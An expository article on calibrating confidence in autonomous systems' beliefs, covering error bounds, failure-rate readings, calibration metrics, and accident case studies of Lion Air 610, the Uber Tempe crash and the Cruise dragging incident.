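# Calibrated confidence in machine beliefs: requiring near-certain beliefs to match reality within bounded measurement error

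## What makes a confident machine belief trustworthy

An autonomous system, such as a self-driving car, a drone or an aircraft's autopilot, senses its surroundings and acts without a human command for each action. Its software builds an internal model of the world from sensor measurements and uses that model to choose actions. Engineers call an entry in the model, such as "the car ahead is 40 metres away", a belief. Most beliefs come with a confidence, which is a probability or score that determines how heavily the rest of the software relies on them. Calibration is how closely these confidences match how often such beliefs turn out to be true. It matters most for near-certain beliefs, because the machine acts on them without a further check.

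### From sensor to decision

Engineers call the actual state of the world the ground truth. *A Reference Architecture of Human Cyber-Physical Systems* (Damm, Hess and colleagues, 2024), which presents a general scheme for machines that share tasks with people, defines it as what an omniscient observer would see. In one illustration, a car is travelling at 60 miles an hour. Its model lists the weather as sunny and gives the distance and speed of a neighbouring car. In fact, light rain has begun, and the neighbouring car is closer and faster than the model indicates. The controller still uses the model to brake and steer, since it has no other input.

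A belief can be a probability distribution. In Part III of the same work, Damm, Fränzle and colleagues describe a car at night with an object ahead. The car's model represents the distance as a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) centred on 115 m with a standard deviation of 5 m, and the object's class as two probabilities, 0.8 for a bicycle and 0.2 for a pedestrian. Since 100 m is three standard deviations below the centre of the curve, the model's confidence that the object is at least 100 m away is about 0.9987. Suppose the designer counts a belief as near-certain when its confidence is at least 1 − δ, where δ (delta) is a small number, here 0.01. The threshold is then 0.99, so the belief about distance is near-certain and the belief that the object is a bicycle is not. The object is actually a pedestrian, but the car's wrong guess doesn't break a rule about near-certain beliefs, because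 its confidence was only 0.8.

Measurement error can be random or systematic. Random error, such as electrical noise in a sensor, changes from one reading to the next and shrinks when readings are averaged. Systematic error shifts every reading the same way whenever the same circumstances recur. Several of the distortions that Damm and colleagues list are systematic: radar waves bouncing off tunnel walls produce "ghost" objects, cameras miss pedestrians in certain light, and a classifier mistakes a picture of a person on the side of a truck for a real person. Outright sensor failures are worse, because without error detection they can make a belief differ from the truth by any amount.

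Averaging repeated readings reduces random noise but does not remove a constant error. For example, a laser rangefinder might have random noise of 0.5 m (one standard deviation) and a mounting fault that adds 1.2 m to every reading. The average of 100 independent readings has noise of only 0.05 m, but it is still 1.2 m too long. Software that computes confidence from the scatter of the readings will therefore report high confidence in a wrong distance. Damm and colleagues allow a system to raise its confidence when several observations support the same belief, provided that the observations are stochastically independent. This condition matters because observations can share a source of error, as when two cameras facing the same low sun both miss the same pedestrian.

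### The requirement

Besides δ, a design needs an error bound ε (epsilon), the largest difference between estimate and truth that it assumes. This has to cover both kinds of error. With δ and ε fixed, the requirement reads as follows: if confidence in a proposition is at least 1 − δ, the true state lies within ε of some state in which the proposition holds. In symbols, with x for the true state and S for the set of states in which the proposition holds:

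confidence(S) ≥ 1 − δ ⟹ distance(x, S) ≤ ε

This requirement allows a near-certain belief to be false, but it limits how far from true the belief can be. Suppose the proposition is "the car ahead is at least 40 m away" and ε is 1.5 m. The requirement is still met if the car is 38.5 m away, because that is within 1.5 m of a distance at which the proposition is true. An instrument with an error of 1.5 m can hardly support a stricter requirement, because it cannot distinguish 39 m from 40 m.

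Often the designer needs the proposition itself to be true. If the car needs 40 m to stop, for example, the true distance must be at least 40 m. The designer can ensure this by requiring the proposition to hold for every state within ε of the estimate, since the true state is one of them. If the estimate is 42 m and ε is 1.5 m, the true distance lies between 40.5 m and 43.5 m, so the car may rely on the belief. If the estimate were 41 m, the range would be 39.5 m to 42.5 m, and the true distance might be less than 40 m even though the estimate satisfies the proposition.

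A shorter way to run the same check is to compare ε with the robustness margin, which is the distance between the estimate and the threshold. The estimate of 42 m is above the 40 m threshold by 2 m, which is more than ε. The idea comes from signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) defines the margin as how much a signal can change before the statement about it switches between true and false. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) gives the arithmetic for a single threshold. The margin of "value at least c" is the value minus c, and the margin of "value at most c" is c minus the value. Two statements joined by "and" have the smaller of their two margins, and two joined by "or" have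 the larger. At an estimate of 42 m, "at least 40 m" has a margin of 2 m and "at most 60 m" has a margin of 18 m, so "at least 40 m and at most 60 m" has a margin of 2 m.

The sign of the margin indicates whether the statement is true, and its size indicates how much error the statement can tolerate. The margin can be compared with ε because it is Lipschitz continuous in the signal, a property given in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026). This means that a change in the signal moves the margin by at most a fixed multiple of that change, provided that the formulas inside the statement behave in the same way. For a plain threshold the multiple is 1, so an error of at most 1.5 m reduces a 2 m margin by at most 1.5 m, leaving at least 0.5 m. When the statement covers a stretch of time, the relevant error is the largest at any moment in that stretch, not the average.

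ε is a distance that limits how far off a belief may be, while δ is a probability that concerns how often a belief may be wrong. They are easy to confuse because both look like an allowance for being slightly wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, makes the same distinction in *Infinite Certainty*, where he explains that 99% confidence that 2 + 2 = 4 does not mean the sum is correct to within 1%. ε also has no natural meaning for some beliefs, such as the belief that an object is a pedestrian. For class labels like this, a designer has to invent a distance between classes or set ε to zero, in which case the requirement is simply that near-certain propositions are true.

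### How often the requirement may fail

As written, the requirement allows no exceptions, but real sensors sometimes exceed their error bounds, and engineers use the requirement in three senses that are easy to confuse. A belief counts as wrong here if the true state lies more than ε from every state in which the proposition holds. Under the never-fail reading, no near-certain belief may be wrong. Under the conditional reading, at most a fraction δ of near-certain beliefs may be wrong. The overall reading puts a small limit on the probability, across all cases, near-certain or not, that a belief is both near-certain and wrong. It is similar to "integrity risk" in aviation, the probability that an error exceeds the permitted limit without a timely warning.

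The never-fail reading follows logically if the measurement error never exceeds its bound. But Gaussian noise has no largest value, and a blocked or broken sensor can be off by any amount, so a hard bound is an assumption about the sensor and its operating conditions (the places, weather and traffic that the guarantees are meant to cover). A mathematical proof can use this assumption to derive guarantees for the rest of the design, but it cannot establish that the sensor's error stays within the bound.

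One line of probability connects the other two readings:

P(near-certain and wrong) = P(near-certain) × P(wrong, given near-certain)

Suppose a design meets an overall limit of 1 in 10,000. What that implies for a single near-certain belief depends entirely on how often near-certainty occurs:

| Share of cases that are near-certain | Near-certain beliefs that may be wrong |
| --- | --- |
| 99% | about 1 in 9,900 |
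| 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 |
| 0.01% | all of them |

In the 1% row, a million cases contain 10,000 near-certain beliefs, and the overall limit permits 100 of those to be wrong. An engineer who quotes "one in ten thousand" for such a system is correct about its overall error rate, but misleads anyone about to act on one of its confident outputs, because up to one in a hundred of those can be wrong.

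The situation in the bottom row can arise in ordinary driving. In one such case, the car ahead in a traffic jam always sits at 38 m, and the sensor overshoots by 3.5 m or more once in 10,000 measurements. The software declares "at least 40 m" whenever the estimate reaches 41.5 m. It therefore makes that declaration once in 10,000 measurements and is wrong each time, because the margin check selects exactly the measurements with large errors. A bound on how often large errors occur is therefore enough to establish the overall reading, but the conditional reading also requires an argument about where those errors fall.

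Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, face the same problem with laser-scanner (LiDAR) detection of cars. Their software accepts a detection when its uncertainty is below a threshold and withholds it otherwise. For each frame of sensor data, they take the share of accepted detections that are wrong, counting a frame with no accepted detections as zero. The safety target limits the average of this share over all frames. So if the fraction of frames with any accepted detection is below the limit, the design meets the target even when every accepted detection is wrong.

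Whether the conditional or the overall reading is appropriate depends on how the figure will be used. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) studies classifiers that may decline to answer. It recommends the conditional reading, "selective risk", for telling a patient how far to trust the one diagnosis that the system has accepted. Selective risk is the probability of error among accepted predictions. For comparing methods across many thresholds, the paper prefers the overall reading, "generalized risk", which is the probability that a prediction is accepted and wrong. Similarly, a regulator can use the overall figure to measure the harm from a fleet of vehicles over a year, while a braking controller that has just received a near-certain belief needs the conditional one. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration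 in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) reports the overall figure as a "False Trust" rate, the number of high-confidence wrong predictions divided by the number of all predictions.

The conditional reading also takes more data to test. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 near-certain beliefs are wrong takes 299 independent near-certain cases with no errors. If near-certainty occurs 1% of the time, that requires about 30,000 cases in all. Consecutive frames of one drive resemble each other, so they are not independent cases. When Patel and Jung counted whole recorded sequences instead of frames, neither of the two public driving datasets they used was large enough to support any of their target limits.

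### Checking confidence against outcomes

Checking confidence usually requires a record of past beliefs, each with its confidence and the truth from a better instrument or a human label. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a model as perfectly calibrated if, for every p from 0 to 1, a share p of its predictions with confidence p is correct. Of 100 predictions at 0.8, about 80 should be right. This standard is demanding at high confidence, since 99.99% confidence, as Yudkowsky points out in *Infinite Certainty*, amounts to claiming that one could make 10,000 independent statements of the same kind and be wrong about once. Perfect calibration would imply the conditional reading, because every near-certain belief has confidence of at least 1 − δ, so at most a share δ of them would be wrong.

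A reliability diagram shows how closely a system's confidence matches its accuracy. The analyst sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and plots the accuracy in each bin against the average confidence there. Points on the diagonal indicate calibration, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Guo and colleagues drew these diagrams for two image classifiers on the same 100-class set of photographs. A five-layer network of an older design lay near the diagonal. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its confidence far exceeded its accuracy. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) examines predictors that estimate from camera images whether a vehicle will stay safe, and describes how, before correction, they are commonly too confident in whichever outcome they rate more likely.

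Expected calibration error (ECE) compresses the diagram into one number. For each bin, take the absolute gap between accuracy and average confidence, weight it by the share of predictions in the bin, and add up:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. An ECE of zero means perfect calibration. Weighting bins by size causes trouble for safety because a small bin of near-certain beliefs barely affects the score. For example, a system might hold 10,000 beliefs, of which 9,900 have confidence 0.70 and are right exactly 70% of the time, while the other 100 have confidence 0.99 and are right 79% of the time. The first bin contributes nothing to the ECE and the second contributes 0.01 × 0.20. The total is 0.002, an excellent score, even though the near-certain beliefs are wrong 21% of the time instead of 1%.

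In *Beyond ECE*, Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026) prove that for any dataset with at least one wrong prediction, some assignment of confidences keeps ECE below 1/n while making overconfidence, on their own measure, arbitrarily large. They argue that a gap at confidence c should count relative to 1 − c, since a shortfall of 0.05 raises the error rate from 45% to 50% at confidence 0.55 but doubles it, from 5% to 10%, at 0.95. Their replacement, the calibrated size ratio, adds 1/(1 − c) for each wrong prediction and divides the sum by n. A calibrated system scores about 1, and a score of 10 means that the errors would be normal for a dataset ten times as large. The example with 10,000 beliefs scores only 1.2, but by their formula for chance variation that is about 11 standard deviations too high, so the measure clearly detects overconfidence that barely affects ECE.

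Martin-Maroto and colleagues also say that most predictions have low confidence, so ECE mainly describes the harmless ones. I would not rely on that claim for every system, because some networks put nearly all their predictions in the top confidence bin, and for those networks ECE mostly measures high-confidence predictions.

A bin from 0.9 to 1.0 combines beliefs at 0.92 with beliefs at 0.995, so underconfidence at one level can cancel overconfidence at the other in the bin's average.

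Calibration errors can also cancel between circumstances. Suppose a car holds all its near-certain beliefs at confidence 0.99, and nine in ten of them arise by day. If 0.1% of the daytime beliefs and 9.1% of the nighttime beliefs are wrong, the pooled error rate is exactly 1%. The reliability diagram is then perfect at that point and the conditional reading holds for the year as a whole, even though one near-certain belief in eleven is wrong at night. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) describes the general effect. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports a measured case where the pooled diagram lies close to the diagonal although one group of questions is overconfident by 0.22.

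One remedy is to report the calibration error of the worst bin instead of the average across bins. Guo and colleagues recommend this figure, the maximum calibration error, for high-risk uses. *Socrates Loss* (2026) leaves it out because it is unstable when bins hold few cases. In a bin of 20 cases, one extra error changes the accuracy by 0.05. For near-certain beliefs, it is still worth examining the top bin separately, along with the number of cases in it. When *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) sorted language models' predictions about proofs into five confidence levels, the two highest levels had the largest gaps between confidence and accuracy for almost all the models.

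### Calibrated and useless

If a system is right 70% of the time and gives every belief a confidence of 0.70, its expected calibration error is zero. It also satisfies all three readings of the requirement, because it never produces a near-certain belief. But a car that relied on it would have to brake or hand control to a person at every decision that required near-certainty.

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, found that a small model's stated confidence stayed nearly constant even when its accuracy collapsed. The model, which reads images and text, answered four-option questions about 100 photographs of food, first with clean pictures and then with blur, glare, compression and other damage. Its stated confidence averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. That looked reasonably calibrated on clean pictures, where the model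 was right 99% of the time. In severe low light, accuracy fell to 22%, below the 25% expected from blind guessing, but average stated confidence was still 0.87. Under mild damage, the probabilities that the model assigned internally to its own words distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than its stated confidence did, but in severe low light they too dropped by only about 0.06. The exact figures are rough because the test used only 100 pictures of one kind, though a fall from 99% to 22% is far too large to be due to chance.

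A belief can also meet the requirement trivially if ε is made large enough. Robot planners often work with a prediction region, a set of states meant to contain the true one with probability at least 1 − α, where the user sets α to a small value. Marques and Berenson (2026), in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, observe that a region covering every possible state always satisfies this condition but is useless for planning. They therefore want regions to be as small as possible, and smaller where the uncertainty is lower. In the distance example, an ε of 1.5 m means that the car can rely on "at least 40 m" once the estimate reaches 41.5 m. Statistical methods can derive such an ε from recorded data, but if the result is 10 m, the car has to wait for an estimate of 50 m, which it may never get in dense traffic.

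Low confidence is useful when a system has something to fall back on. Guo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its camera network is unsure whether there is an obstruction. So a specification needs to set a minimum level of usefulness as well as a maximum level of error. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states requirements this way, as the rates of errors and of correct outputs that remain after filtering. It rejects a fixed confidence threshold as a requirement because, without precise calibration, the same score means different things in different networks, and engineers must find a suitable threshold again after each retraining.

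A strict threshold can reject many correct detections. For every limit that their detector met, Patel and Jung also report the share of correct detections that it kept. When the count was by frames, some thresholds still met the limit after a move to new conditions, such as from clear weather to rain. But those thresholds rejected most of the correct detections, and each rejection meant that the software planning the vehicle's path did not receive the detection of a real car.

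## Three accidents in which a machine acted on a false belief

After an accident, investigators can compare a machine's recorded data with what was really there. They did so after Lion Air flight 610 crashed in 2018, after an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, the same year, and after a 2023 collision in San Francisco in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman along the street. In each case, software acted on a false belief. Investigators also criticised the companies and, in the two fatal accidents, the regulators.

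A belief can fail in several ways. A broken bound means that the measurement error exceeds the ε that the design assumed, so software that works exactly as specified produces a wrong result. An unstable belief keeps changing while the thing it describes stays the same, so any program that needs a consistent record, for instance to work out where an object is heading, has to start again at each change. A missing possibility is a truth that the model cannot represent or that the software never checks for. If a classifier has only the classes car and bicycle, its probabilities for the two add up to 1 even when the object is a horse, so it may give 0.99 for a bicycle although the sensors work perfectly.

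Detecting each of these failures requires different evidence. An independent instrument can show that a measurement error exceeded its bound, and a log of the belief over time shows whether it was stable. To find a missing possibility, someone has to compare the model's list of alternatives with what occurs on the road or in the air.

The investigators' accounts contain sensor readings, object classes and actions, but no probabilities, so it is unknown whether any of the false beliefs was near-certain in the requirement's sense. The accounts do show that the software relied on those beliefs.

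### Lion Air flight 610

Flight 610, a Boeing 737-8 (MAX), crashed into the sea about 11 minutes after taking off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's national transport safety committee, lists a miscalibrated angle-of-attack sensor among the contributing factors. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.

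The aircraft had two of these sensors, one on each side of the forward fuselage. The left one read about 21° too high, and the flight recorder shows the difference from the take-off run to the end of the flight. Two minutes after lift-off, the left sensor gave 18° and the right one −3°.

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) program acted on the left sensor's reading. Boeing had added it so that the MAX, whose engines have larger fans than those of earlier 737s, would handle like its predecessors at high angles of attack. It worked only when the pilots flew by hand with the flaps retracted. If the measured angle exceeded a threshold that depended on speed, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It used only one sensor per flight. The left and right flight-control computers alternated between flights, and the left one always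 controlled MCAS on the first flight after power-up, as it did here. The program's belief was that the aircraft was flying at a high angle of attack, but the true angle was about 21° lower than the sensor's reading.

The flaps first reached the fully retracted position at 23:22:33 UTC, and the automatic trim pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The pilots then extended the flaps again. Between 23:25:27, when the flaps were back up, and the end of the recording at 23:31:54, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. A pilot could stop each push with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. But using the switches also reset MCAS, which started another push five seconds later because the measured angle was still high.

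The captain countered the pushes with enough opposite trim to keep control. The first officer, who took over at 23:30:54, mostly trimmed for only a second or two at a time. Within 50 seconds the stabiliser setting fell from 5.4 units to 0.3, where 0 is full nose-down. Holding the nose up eventually took a pull of 103 pounds on the control column, although the regulations allow no more than 75.

The aircraft did have plausibility checks. Two computers monitored the sensor's electrical circuits and would have discarded its reading after a circuit fault, but a misaligned sensor with sound circuits would pass this check. Another check compared the two sensors. If they differed by at least 10° for 10 seconds, the pilots' displays were supposed to show the message "AOA DISAGREE". The message had no effect on MCAS. It also never appeared on flight 610, because a software error made it work only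 on aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air, like about 80% of airlines, had not chosen. Boeing had found the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and scheduled the correction for 2020.

The stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran for most of the flight and seemed to confirm the false reading. Each angle-of-attack sensor contains two devices that measure the rotation of the same vane, one for the stall warning and one for the unit that supplies MCAS. Both devices in the faulty sensor were misaligned, so their agreement was no evidence that the aircraft was close to a stall.

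The sensor's constant error of 21° clearly broke the bound. KNKT gives no ε for MCAS, but the error exceeds both the repair manual's strictest calibration tolerance for the sensor, 0.03°, and the 10° threshold for the missing alert.

#### Why one sensor was considered enough

Boeing relied on one sensor because of how it had rated the consequences of a false activation. It rated them "major" in normal flight, a category that permits a failure probability of up to 1 in 100,000. The next category, "hazardous", permits at most 1 in 10 million, and meeting that limit generally requires two sensors.

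KNKT estimates that the MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours by the time of the accident. With two sensors on each aircraft, that is one failure in a million sensor hours, which meets the limit for "major" but not for "hazardous". A rate based on a single failure is very uncertain, but KNKT also cites 25 stick-shaker activations on 737s over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, mostly because of angle-of-attack failures. That is roughly one in 10 million hours, which nearly meets the "hazardous" limit.

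The rating was the weaker part of the argument. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly to a false activation within three seconds. Its simulator tests used a stabiliser movement of 0.6°, the original limit of a single MCAS push. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5° at low speed but did not repeat the test at that setting. Two uncorrected pushes of 2.5° are enough to reach full nose-down. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but considered them no worse than a single one because they expected pilots to correct each one with trim. The tests also left out the false airspeed and altitude warnings that a faulty angle-of-attack sensor sets off at the same time.

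A failure rate per flight hour is also an overall figure, in the sense of the previous section, and is a poor guide to how far to trust MCAS once it has activated. Boeing did not expect airline crews to encounter MCAS in normal operation. If genuine activations are that rare, a large share of activations can be false even when sensor failures are rare too.

#### Repairs, records and oversight

The sensor's error most likely began when Xtra Aerospace repaired the sensor in November 2017. The company had no written instructions for one of the test instruments it used. A wrong switch setting on that instrument can introduce such an error and also hide it in the final test. The local office of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, had accepted the instrument without noticing that the instructions were missing.

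An engineer in Denpasar fitted the sensor on 28 October 2018 but did not record the values from the installation test. KNKT could not establish whether he had carried out the test properly. When Boeing and US investigators later ran the same test on a sensor with a deliberate error of 33°, the sensor failed.

That evening the aircraft flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same fault. After 12 MCAS activations the crew switched off the stabiliser's electric trim and flew on. In the maintenance log they did not mention the stick shaker or that they had switched off the trim, so the next crew and the mechanics in Jakarta lacked the most useful information about the fault. The pilots of flight 610 also had no description of MCAS, because Boeing, with the FAA's agreement, had left it out of the manuals and the training. KNKT also found that Boeing had not submitted the updated safety analysis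 and that the FAA had not sufficiently overseen the certification work it delegated to Boeing.

After the crash, Boeing issued a bulletin that pointed pilots to the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. On 10 March 2019 another 737-8 (MAX), operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed, and that accident also involved a false angle-of-attack reading. KNKT recommended that the FAA and other regulators review the assumptions manufacturers make about pilots' behaviour when they design aircraft. Boeing promised to make the disagreement alert work before the MAX returned to service. It also redesigned how the angle-of-attack sensors work with MCAS, according to Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report*.

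When one sensor reads 18° and the other −3°, software can tell from the comparison that at least one is wrong, but not which. The most it can safely do is stop acting on either.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, at 9:58 p.m., an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. It was driving itself at about 44 mph, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

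The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, about 350 feet (107 m) ahead. The system tracked her from then on, but never classified her as a pedestrian:

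| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
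| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, on a collision course |

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how the software used an object's class to predict its movement. The software assigned the object a goal based on its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, this was normally to continue along the lane. The software then generated possible paths from the goal and the object's earlier positions, its tracking history. When the class changed, it no longer used the tracking history. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as standing still and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

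Without the history, a program has only a person's last position and can't calculate their speed from it. Suppose a person is 6 m from the car's lane, then 4.6 m a second later and 3.2 m a second after that. From these three positions, a program can calculate a walking speed of 1.4 m/s and predict that the person will enter the lane in a little over two seconds.

In Tempe, the system therefore predicted a stationary object after nearly every change of class. When the class stayed the same for a moment, the software had some history again, but it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along the lane. Neither prediction placed the woman in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact.

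The software's belief was unstable, and the goals it could assign to pedestrians away from a crosswalk did not include crossing the road. It could predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed, but only while it continuously classified the person as a pedestrian. Uber's staff knew that people crossed there. The test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators reported meeting pedestrians in the middle of the block, and their training covered the situation.

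Nothing indicates that the measurement error exceeded its bound. The car's system reported no sensor failures, although the NTSB gives no figures for position error. Her measured position may have been accurate throughout, while the prediction of where she would be a few seconds later was wrong. An error bound on an object's present position would not have caught the wrong prediction. The requirement must also cover predictions if a vehicle uses them to plan its braking.

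#### One second without braking

The software detected a collision course 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, as it was designed to do whenever preventing a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. The delay was meant to give the system time to verify the hazard or the operator time to take over.

Uber had introduced this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The delay served as a plausibility check on the belief that a collision was coming, but not on the belief that the road was clear, which had let the car continue at full speed for more than four seconds.

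When the delay ended, the strongest braking the system allowed could no longer prevent the collision. In such cases, the system was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually, but not to brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car could have just stopped in time if the system had already predicted correctly 2.5 seconds before impact, when it settled on the class "bicycle". The car was then about 47 m away, and a full stop from 44.6 mph within the system's own braking limits takes about 42 m, ignoring processing delays. At 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 m remained.

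#### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds before the crash until about one second before it. The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency contributed to the crash, and the NTSB traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The board also cited the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

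Several of Uber's decisions had removed protection. A few months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving, because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations suggested that these functions might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

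When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its software kept an object's tracking history after reclassifying the object, and could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road anywhere. Uber had also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact, and reactivated Volvo's systems. Each car again carried two operators and drove a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph.

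Uber then simulated the crash with the new software, which correctly classified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. The result supports the diagnosis, but Uber ran the test itself on an accident whose details it already knew, so the test is weak evidence of how the software would handle other rare situations. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, but only for speeds of up to 25 mph.

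The NTSB recommended that Uber finish setting up a formal safety management system. It asked NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, to require companies that test automated vehicles to submit safety self-assessments, and to evaluate those assessments. It also asked Arizona to require companies to apply for permission to test, and to include in the application a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators.

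### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian at Fifth and Market streets in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to Fortune (2024), the Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her for 20 feet (6 m) as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

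Cruise itself commissioned the most detailed investigations. According to a Cruise statement, the engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators and the media. Koopman (2024), who studied the accident from these two reports, notes that the public version of the technical analysis is redacted.

Before the impact, the car's beliefs were correct. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent determined the car had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan. The software then classified the collision as a side impact, so it made the car pull over.

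Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists the errors that Exponent blamed for this response. The system failed to locate the woman, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and was wrong about the car's own location. The car was already in the kerbside lane, so it did not need to pull over. Fox Business also reports that Exponent found no fault in the sensors or maintenance.

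The wide-angle camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact to the final stop. Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024) reports that the system briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

A missing possibility fits this accident best, though it took a different form than in Tempe. Cruise's software could represent pedestrians and had tracked this one moments earlier, but when the car began to move again, the software's model had no entry for a person underneath the car. It is not clear from the published findings whether the software could represent that situation.

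The error about the car's location may also have exceeded its bound, but these accounts don't give its size. A small error can change a belief about lanes, since a car 0.3 m from a lane line has a robustness margin of only 0.3 m.

The accounts do not give the software's confidence in "side impact", nor do they mention a check of this belief against the pedestrian's earlier track. Such a check would have been informative, because when a tracked person directly ahead of a car disappears from view at the moment of a collision, the car has very probably hit that person, who may still be next to it or under it. A system can make that inference even when no camera gives a clear view.

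#### What Cruise told the regulators

The organisational findings mainly concern Cruise's conduct after the accident. Electrek reports that more than 100 Cruise employees knew the full course of the accident before the company met city, state and federal officials the next day. Cruise's representatives did not mention the dragging and relied on a video to show it. Luu's condensed version of the Quinn Emanuel report quotes the California Department of Motor Vehicles as saying that the video Cruise played ended before the dragging.

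The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly for this reason. *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* (Hill, 2024) reports that Quinn Emanuel found "mistakes in judgment" and that Cruise accepted the firm's conclusions. According to Koopman, many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs and the company cut its workforce by 24%.

These failures came after the collision and did not cause the false belief, but they matter for safety because regulators depend on companies for much of what they know about a driverless car's errors. An official who saw only a video that ended at the first stop would have concluded that another driver had thrown a person in front of the car and that the car had behaved correctly after hitting them. The official would not have learned of the defect that led to the dragging.

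In November 2023 Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update that keeps them stationary in similar cases, according to documents posted by US safety regulators (Krisher, 2023). This makes the car's behaviour depend less on a correct belief about the collision, because a stationary car cannot drag anyone, wherever the person is. But the software still has to recognise such a case. A car that stops in a traffic lane after a minor side impact can also obstruct other vehicles or be hit by them, which is why pulling over was the planned response.

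## A design rule that beliefs stay within a set margin of the truth

These accidents involved such different false beliefs that a rule excluding all of them has to apply to any kind of belief. Damm and colleagues propose one for human cyber-physical systems, in which people work with machines whose software controls physical processes. The rule requires a machine's beliefs about every relevant object around it to be within a set margin of the truth once a bounded delay has passed. The margin and delay depend on the machine's goals.

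### Relevance, margin and delay

An object is relevant if it could influence the machine in a way that keeps it from achieving its goals. For a car in Paris, the local weather is relevant and the weather in Seattle is not. Damm and colleagues use this intuitive definition and leave the precise one to a technical report from 2020. They also treat the machine's own faults as part of its environment, because the machine can't control them or observe them directly. The rule therefore covers a car's belief that its radar is working properly.

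*Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Rakow, 2023) formally defines relevance for information instead of objects. A combination of observations, built-in knowledge and possible beliefs is relevant if the machine can perform as well as possible with it but not with any part of it left out. In one example, a vehicle must calculate its average acceleration. It can observe the time, its speed and its position, but rain distorts the position readings. The relevant observations are time and speed. If the vehicle also has built-in knowledge that it will not rain, time and position are an equally good minimal set. So an engineer often cannot say whether a single sensor is relevant without knowing what other information the machine has.

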